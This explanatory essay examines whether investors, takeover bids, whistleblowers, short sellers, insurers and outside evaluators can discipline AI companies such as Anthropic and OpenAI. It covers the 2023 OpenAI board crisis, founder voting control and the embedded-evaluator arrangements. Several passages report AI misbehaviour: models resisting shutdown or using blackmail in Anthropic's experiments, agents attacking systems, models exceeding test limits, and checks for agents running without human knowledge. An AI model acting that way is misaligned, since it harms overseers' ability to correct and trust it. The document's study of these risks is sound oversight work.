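Governments applied some pressure but did not order anyone to stop. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, was already investigating the industry, and a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, after its first pauses. But President Trump rejected new limits on AI. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone, but both companies had already paused some work.

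Fear of losing customers may still have played a part. A provider can easily imagine the consequences of its agents attacking a client's systems instead of a stranger's, and it may have stopped the training to avoid them. This kind of deterrence would not show up in sales figures. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the prospectus warns that models may gain access to other people's systems, but that doesn't settle the question, because companies selling shares to the public routinely list every risk they can think of.

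### Pressure in the other direction

Some customers punish a provider for being careful. The clearest example is the Pentagon, which ended Anthropic's contract because the company would not remove limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic then gained many ordinary users, but they came because the dispute made headlines. A provider that refuses a customer's request without publicity usually loses the customer and gets nothing in return.

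Anthropic's problem with data retention may be another example. Records of what customers' agents do can help a provider discover misconduct, but companies that handle confidential information have good reasons to object to such records. If these customers prefer a provider that keeps fewer records, competition will make misconduct harder to find.

Businesses also complain about price far more than about safety. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies considering cheaper models and recounts a consultant's story of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The head of one company told Axios that the risk of firms switching was "existential" for the AI business. That sort of pressure will make it harder for a provider to pay for slow, careful testing.

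In February 2026 Anthropic changed its main safety policy, which had included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and described the change as a way to avoid slowing down. Anthropic faced the same choice as Shleifer's carpet maker, who must decide whether to hire children when his rivals do.

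The new policy took effect on 24 February, four days before Claude reached the top of the app store. The people who downloaded Claude that weekend were rewarding Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The policy's weaker promise evidently didn't put them off, but most of them had probably never heard of it.

According to Zvi, Anthropic's prospectus takes a similar position. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will slow the development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does too. The company also argues that it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to help build their successors. These statements show how Anthropic expects competition to affect a company that slows down on its own. They don't show that Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because no public account describes it pausing development under that promise before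 the change.

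## Can investors or a hostile bidder discipline an AI company?

Customers can leave an AI provider, but they can't replace the people who run it. Shareholders of an ordinary company can replace its managers by voting or by selling to a bidder. At OpenAI, the board tried unsuccessfully to replace the chief executive in 2023, and an outside group tried unsuccessfully to buy control in 2025.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

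OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it moved its business into a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's directors controlled this company and chose their own successors. Their duty was to the mission of building safe AI for everyone's benefit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the company but had no part in choosing the directors.

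Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, reconstruct what happened that November:

- *17 November.* Four of the six directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed, and announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. The chairman, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice.
- *18 and 19 November.* Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture-capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to take Altman back. Around this time an OpenAI executive told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. One replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The board appointed another interim chief executive, and Microsoft said it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.
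- *20 November.* About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although he was one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman.
- *22 November.* The board gave way. Altman got his job back, all but one of the directors agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

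The board hired a new chief executive despite the investors' complaints, and backed down only after the staff threatened to leave. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If nine in ten employees left the hardware chain, its owners would still have the shops and the inventory. An AI company that lost as many would keep its computers and existing models, but it would struggle to build the next one. A hostile bidder who upset the staff would have the same problem.

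It is unclear how much the dispute was about safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because Altman seemed to be rushing products out and hiding things from them, but admit that the directors may simply have disliked him. According to Fortune (2026), former directors later testified that he had misled them, which could get a chief executive dismissed at any company. The employees also had mixed motives, since some owned part of a business that was close to collapse.

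### The bid that no shareholder could accept

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would keep a large stake in the company but give up control. On 10 February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and owned its rival xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest. Altman publicly refused the same day, and the board rejected the offer four days later. Musk said he wanted OpenAI to return to safety and open-source software. His lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped the December plan.

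Musk couldn't bypass OpenAI's managers and make his offer to shareholders, because a nonprofit has none. OpenAI therefore didn't need a poison pill. Only the directors could accept the offer, and they had no reason to hand control to a competitor.

The bid probably made it harder for OpenAI to buy out the nonprofit cheaply, since it put a public price on control. But in Fried and Reiter's account, officials had more influence on the outcome. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' profits, which SoftBank had made a condition of new funding.

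Investors' money changed how much profit they could take, while public officials decided who stayed in charge. In May 2026, a jury found against Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

### Who can replace whom now

Founders or nonprofit bodies control the main American AI companies.

| Company | Who has control | What other shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Two-thirds of the other votes can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements |
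| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters; a trust elects four of the seven directors | Cast the other 49.9% of the votes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each | Vote, but not outvote the founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes | Vote, but not outvote him |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | Vote, but not outvote him |

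OpenAI's shareholders would struggle to use even the power in the table. When the company restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned 27% and the Foundation 26%, so Microsoft had over a third of the shares outside the Foundation. If votes matched stakes, Microsoft could block any removal by itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, but the law doesn't specify how. OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and a committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general insisted on these terms and can step in if OpenAI breaks them, though Fried and Reiter doubt they would be willing or able to.

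Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but at first a large enough majority of investors could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic never published the size of that majority. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust might therefore be unable to do anything investors disliked.

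Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders have voted through a company called Founder LLC, in which a simple majority decides, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders. By Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The founders lose their special votes only if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, and then only after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

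UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this voting structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors. The offer price of $83 a share valued the whole company at about $1.1 trillion. Four people could still outvote a bidder who bought every share sold to the public.

### What investors can still do

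Investors can refuse to provide more money, as SoftBank threatened to do. This gives them the most power over a company that needs cash soon, which Anthropic does not. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, with $69.8 billion of its spending commitments due within a year. The listing and a private share sale then raised another $107.3 billion. Anthropic will probably need investors again eventually, because its spending commitments total $895 billion.

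Shareholders can also sell. Each founder has about 240 million shares, based on the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the first day's closing price of just over $97, each stake was worth about $23 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each founder more than $2 billion on paper. In Admati and Pfleiderer's argument, losses like this make the threat to sell effective.

But the near-term share price may matter less to Anthropic's founders, who have agreed not to sell for up to a year and have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders with more than 0.5% of the company face the same restriction, so some of the best-informed investors can't easily threaten to sell.

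Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, although most such votes don't bind the company. At Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5% of the votes in February 2024. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes, a proposal with the same level of support among the other shareholders would get less than 15%, and one they all backed would get only 39%.

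The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about children's safety. The activists had evidently found a problem that would cost shareholders money, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore them.

### How share prices respond to faults in AI

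The best-known fall in a share price after an AI mistake came in February 2023, when an advertisement showed Google's chatbot Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value that day, or nearly 8%. The mistake harmed nobody, and investors were probably worried about Google falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI, not about the safety of its AI.

The break-ins of summer 2026 offer no such test, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded. Microsoft and Amazon were, but each owned only part of an AI company and had large businesses of its own, so a modest share-price reaction would be hard to detect.

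Anthropic's listing gives some indirect evidence. The company had disclosed the incidents and other possible misconduct in its prospectus. It still sold its shares above its initial price range, and they rose 17% on the first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors might have paid more without the warnings, and new shares often jump on their first day. But Zvi estimates from prediction markets that news of slower revenue growth had cut Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. Investors seem to have been watching revenue, whatever they thought of the risks.

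### What Anthropic tells investors about its models

According to CBS News, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its models might resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation, as some did in its own experiments. The company expects such behaviour to have more serious consequences as models act more independently. It warns that if models help build their successors, they may pass on faults that are hard to detect, and that new models may arrive too fast for proper testing.

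Zvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays the danger down, mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Press reports gave the opposite impression by collecting the most alarming passages. Either way, a warning that a model may misbehave does little to help an investor compare Anthropic with a competitor. The investor would need to know how often each company's models had misbehaved, in what conditions, and what the company did about it.

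Investors can't yet read OpenAI's draft prospectus, because the company submitted it confidentially in June 2026. A coalition of more than 50 nonprofits has asked the SEC to make OpenAI fully disclose the risks of its unusual structure, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026).

### Does protection from bidders make AI companies safer?

Careful testing, like wasteful spending by managers, can keep a company below its potential value. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion because its managers hold back models they consider dangerous, and would be worth $1.4 trillion under managers who released them. A bidder could pay a 30% premium, replace the managers and gain about $100 billion. If the current managers were already releasing those models, no bidder could make money by taking over and stopping the releases.

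A bidder would act against reckless managers only if he expected their recklessness to cost the company more than it brought in. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused an accident that did $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1.4 trillion, and the victims would bear most of the rest. Insurance may not cover the difference, since Anthropic says the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure.

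This is a good argument for protecting careful managers from takeovers. But the same votes also protect careless managers, and the people with the votes can change their minds. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development even though no hostile bidder was threatening it, and the trust did not prevent the change.

Fried and Reiter also think that people whom investors can't remove may do harm by enforcing a mission badly. Their main example is the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own members. In 2021 the board announced that it would end sales in Israel by not renewing a licence there. After boycotts, lawsuits and the loss of billions of dollars in market value, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream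 there.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and some of the researchers most concerned about safety eventually left. But these are only two cases, and Ben & Jerry's board had worked quietly for two decades before its dispute. It's also hard to know whether OpenAI would have been safer if the directors had done nothing. Fried and Reiter's most useful point for AI is probably that one cautious company achieves little if its competitors release what it holds back.

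A commentary on LexBlog argues that a company's leaders matter more than its structure. OpenAI had more formal protection for its mission than Anthropic, but according to the commentary, Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 and OpenAI did not visibly resist them. However, the Pentagon reportedly agreed to similar limits with OpenAI, which makes the comparison less clear.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its models were safe and not to bend to business or political pressure. Public shareholders can't remove him, whether he keeps that promise or breaks it. The trust could elect directors who would dismiss him, unless the founders and employees overruled it.

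## Who supplies the information that market discipline needs?

Anthropic's public shareholders can't remove Amodei, but they could sell their shares, and customers could leave, if they learned that the company's models were more dangerous than it had admitted. Somebody has to discover the danger first, and managers who know about a fault often have good reason to keep quiet.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

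Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who set off the exposure. For Enron they credit the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. In about a third of the cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table lists the main groups that exposed the other 152.

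| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | What it brought them |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | In 82% of cases with a named employee, the person reported dismissal, pressure to leave or changed duties |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | A profit when the share price fell |
| Financial analysts | About 14% | Less risk of demotion, but no more promotions |
| Journalists | 13% | Better jobs than comparable colleagues |
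| Industry regulators | 13% | Unknown |
| Auditors | 10.5% | Half soon lost the client |

The SEC, shareholders and law firms together exposed only 13% of the frauds, and banks exposed none. Employees and industry regulators are good at exposing fraud because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, while a shareholder would have to go looking for it. Journalists matter more in the biggest cases. Their share rose to 24% when Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed.

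Financial rewards also encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where companies get much of their revenue from the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. In an earlier draft, Dyck and colleagues reported that the rewards had not led to more frivolous lawsuits.

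Legal protection seems to have done less. In 2002 Congress gave employees who report fraud at listed companies some protection against retaliation. The study found no sign that more of them came forward, but it had only about two years of data after the change. It also covers only people who decided to speak, and those who stayed silent probably expected worse consequences. It can't show who might have exposed the frauds that stayed hidden, which probably outnumber the ones that came out.

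### Why paid auditors stay quiet

Auditors have better access to a company's books than any other outsider, but the company pays them. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a fraud had a 50% chance of losing the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% for auditors who missed or ignored a fraud that someone else exposed, and 5% for auditors of large companies in general. The 50% figure is based on only about sixteen auditors, some of whom may have resigned. The study found no significant evidence that auditors won new clients by exposing a fraud.

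Customers did not punish bad auditors. Research that Dyck and colleagues cite found that the quality of Arthur Andersen's work was known to have declined before Enron collapsed, yet the firm kept its market share. Managers who want a lenient audit have no reason to leave a lenient auditor.

Stricter rules seem to have helped. After a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of fraud exposures rose from 6% to 24%. Auditors were also frightened by what had just happened to Andersen, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

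### Short sellers and paid whistleblowers

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Suppose a fund suspects the hardware chain of falsifying its accounts. It borrows 20,000 shares and sells them at the inflated price of $80. If the fraud comes out and the price falls to $39.20, as in the earlier example, the fund makes $816,000, so it can afford to spend a few hundred thousand dollars on investigators. A shareholder who paid for the same investigation would lose money on her own shares.

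*Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) reports that short selling rose steadily over the 19 months before a company's false accounts came to light, and rose more when the misconduct was severe. Frauds that attracted more short selling came out sooner, and the company's share price rose less while the fraud lasted. Short sellers may partly be picking frauds that were about to come out anyway, but investors still benefit from the smaller price rise.

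Companies often fight back against short sellers. Lamont's *Go Down Fighting* studied 266 companies that threatened short sellers, took action against them or accused them of crimes or lies. Over the following year these companies' shares trailed the market by about 2% a month, which suggests that the short sellers were usually right that the shares were overpriced. But even a short seller who is eventually proved right may lose money first, because a short position loses money for as long as the price rises. Wirecard's shares rose for more than two years after the first accusations against it.

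In 2010, Congress extended cash rewards to tips about securities fraud. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30% of what it collects from the offenders. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded just over $60 million to 48 people that year and received about 27,000 tips, 12,000 of them from two people.

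SEC whistleblower awards vary a great deal. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, reports that they totalled $600 million in 2023. In the 2026 fiscal year they had reached $88 million by August, and three people received nearly 90% of it. Wang writes for a site that campaigns for whistleblowers, but Wang's totals for 2025 match the SEC's. An employee thinking of reporting a fraud can't count on a large award, even if her information is good.

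### Who does this for AI

The table lists the main sources of information about AI models and their makers in late 2026.

| Source | Legal status | Who pays | What buyers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | California requires a basic version | The provider | Results the provider publishes |
| METR's reviews | Voluntary | METR's funders | Public reports, without some confidential evidence |
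| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | The British government | Results it chooses to publish |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | The provider or the evaluator | Reports, with some passages removed |
| Illinois audits | Compulsory from 2028 | The provider | Published summaries |
| EU AI Office | Compulsory, enforceable since August 2026 | Taxpayers | Technical information for firms that build on a model |
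| Incident reports in California | Compulsory since January 2026 | The provider | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |

A system card is a provider's own report on a new model's abilities and faults. The provider has complete access to the model, and buyers can read the card for free. But the provider also chooses most of the tests, so the card is like unaudited company accounts. Providers do sometimes publish embarrassing results, such as Anthropic's experiments on blackmail.

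METR comes closest to an outside auditor. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies instead of single models, and examines whether their internal agents could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see unpublished evidence. The companies could veto the release of that evidence but couldn't edit the report. METR also gave each company a private report, and it knows things about these companies that their customers don't.

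METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. So it does not depend on the kind of fee that made auditors reluctant to speak. But METR still needs the companies' permission for inside access, and a company that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, often before release. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes its agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. OpenAI also hires private testers, whom it pays in money or computing time. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews the testers' drafts to remove confidential or risky information but doesn't tie payment to the results. In August 2026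 OpenAI reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. Outside testers can find serious problems, though the testers' own arrangements contributed to these incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

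Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs permission to publish. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could lose more than an evaluation fee, like an accounting firm that sells consulting to a company it audits.

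OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the agreements give the evaluators much less access than an employee has. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises, though Zvi considers this the main purpose of embedding evaluators.

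Six people also can't read everything a large AI company produces. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement.

### What the law requires

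From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers of leading models with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the law could repeat the weakness of company audits. Buyers may also learn little from compliance summaries about how often a model misbehaves. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing and supported the law, argues that credible audits need deep access to unpublished information. Google DeepMind has described a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test questions, so it can't train a model to pass them.

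Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order them withdrawn and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But the Act doesn't require the Office to publish those reports, so customers may never see them.

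California's law has a similar limitation. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the individual reports are confidential. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury and models that deceive their developers to escape control, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. Hugging Face's customers learned of the attack because the company announced it.

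California also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't pay them, and the protection mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. If an engineer owns $10 million of the company's shares and exposes a fault that cuts the share price by 20%, she loses $2 million even if she keeps her job. The SEC's highest reward would cover that loss only if the agency collected nearly $7 million in penalties. The agency pays only for reports of securities law violations, so she would have to show that the company had misled investors, not just that its model was dangerous.

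Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who read about the case are likely to be more careful about what they tell evaluators. That matters because employees were the largest single source of exposures in Dyck and colleagues' data.

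### Would buyers use the information?

Some of this information is already easy to use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic the highest grade in July and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Yet xAI's parent company gained customers among Ramp's firms in October. One month's figures can't show that nobody cared about the grade, but the grade evidently didn't stop xAI from growing.

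The grades cover a company's safety practices, but a firm choosing a purchasing agent needs to know how often each agent breaks its rules in real use. Test results are a poor guide to this if the agents can tell they are being tested. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a more promising source, a pilot that let three outside groups study summaries of how people use Claude. A similar study could look for misconduct by agents, if the company allowed it.

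### Who could profit from finding a fault?

Since Anthropic's listing in November, a short seller has in principle been able to make money by exposing a fault in Claude. A fund that sold $100 million of borrowed shares would gain $5 million from a 5% fall. But the price would fall only if investors expected the fault to cost the company money. A fault that harmed strangers without leading to lawsuits, fines or lost customers might hardly move the price, and the fund would not recover what it paid its investigators. Short sellers can't do this with OpenAI until its shares trade publicly.

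A provider could gain customers by exposing a fault in a competitor's models, but its own models may have the same fault, and the competitor could respond by publishing tests of them. Security firms have fewer reasons to hold back, because a well-publicised discovery brings them clients.

Bounties could reward independent researchers for finding faults. AI companies already pay outsiders who find ways around some of their safeguards, but the companies decide which faults qualify and may insist on secrecy. If 1,000 customers each contributed $1,000, they could offer a $1 million reward and make the findings public. But most would probably free-ride, as shareholders do in Grossman and Hart's model of takeover bids. A government could finance bounties from penalties, as the SEC does, but it would first need a law that penalised the misconduct.

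Insurers avoid this problem because they keep the benefit of what they learn. Suppose an insurer covers the hardware chain against a $10 million loss caused by the chain's purchasing agent. If agent A has a 0.2% chance of causing the loss each year and agent B a 1% chance, the insurer expects to pay $20,000 a year for A and $100,000 for B. An insurer that can tell them apart can offer A's users a lower price than its competitors can, so it has a reason to pay for tests. The chain doesn't have to understand the tests to see that insuring B costs $80,000 a year more.

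Insurers need records of past losses to estimate the chance of a claim, and AI agents are too new to have many. A fault in one popular model could also cause thousands of claims at once, which is far harder to insure than separate accidents. Insurers care about harm to people outside the contract only if those people can make the client pay.

### Is this still market discipline?

Audits, compulsory reports and rewards from public funds are regulation, but the good they do may still be evidence about markets. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, would probably not see regulation and markets as alternatives. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he compares competition to football. If the referee is bad, even the cleanest players start to foul, because otherwise they lose. Companies compete by making safer products only if enforced rules stop them from winning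 in other ways.

Market checks on managers also depend on disclosure rules. The law requires companies to publish audited accounts, which bidders study, and requires activists to disclose large stakes. These rules leave investors to decide what to do with the information. A law that makes AI companies publish audit results works in the same way. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is plainly regulation, because it doesn't leave the decision to investors.

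Strine also wants to make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. He thinks a company whose AI injures someone should not be able to excuse itself by saying it didn't understand the system, and he leans towards making companies liable at first even when they weren't careless. If courts adopted that rule, harm to strangers would reduce profits, so short sellers, insurers and customers would have a financial reason to look for that harm.

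The objection to mandatory disclosure is stronger when the rules are badly designed. Manne's argument against making bidders disclose their plans also applies to short sellers, who would stop investigating if they had to publish their findings before trading. An AI provider that must publish every bad test result, but can choose which tests to run, has a reason to run fewer tests. A disclosure law would therefore have to require some specific tests or let outsiders run their own.
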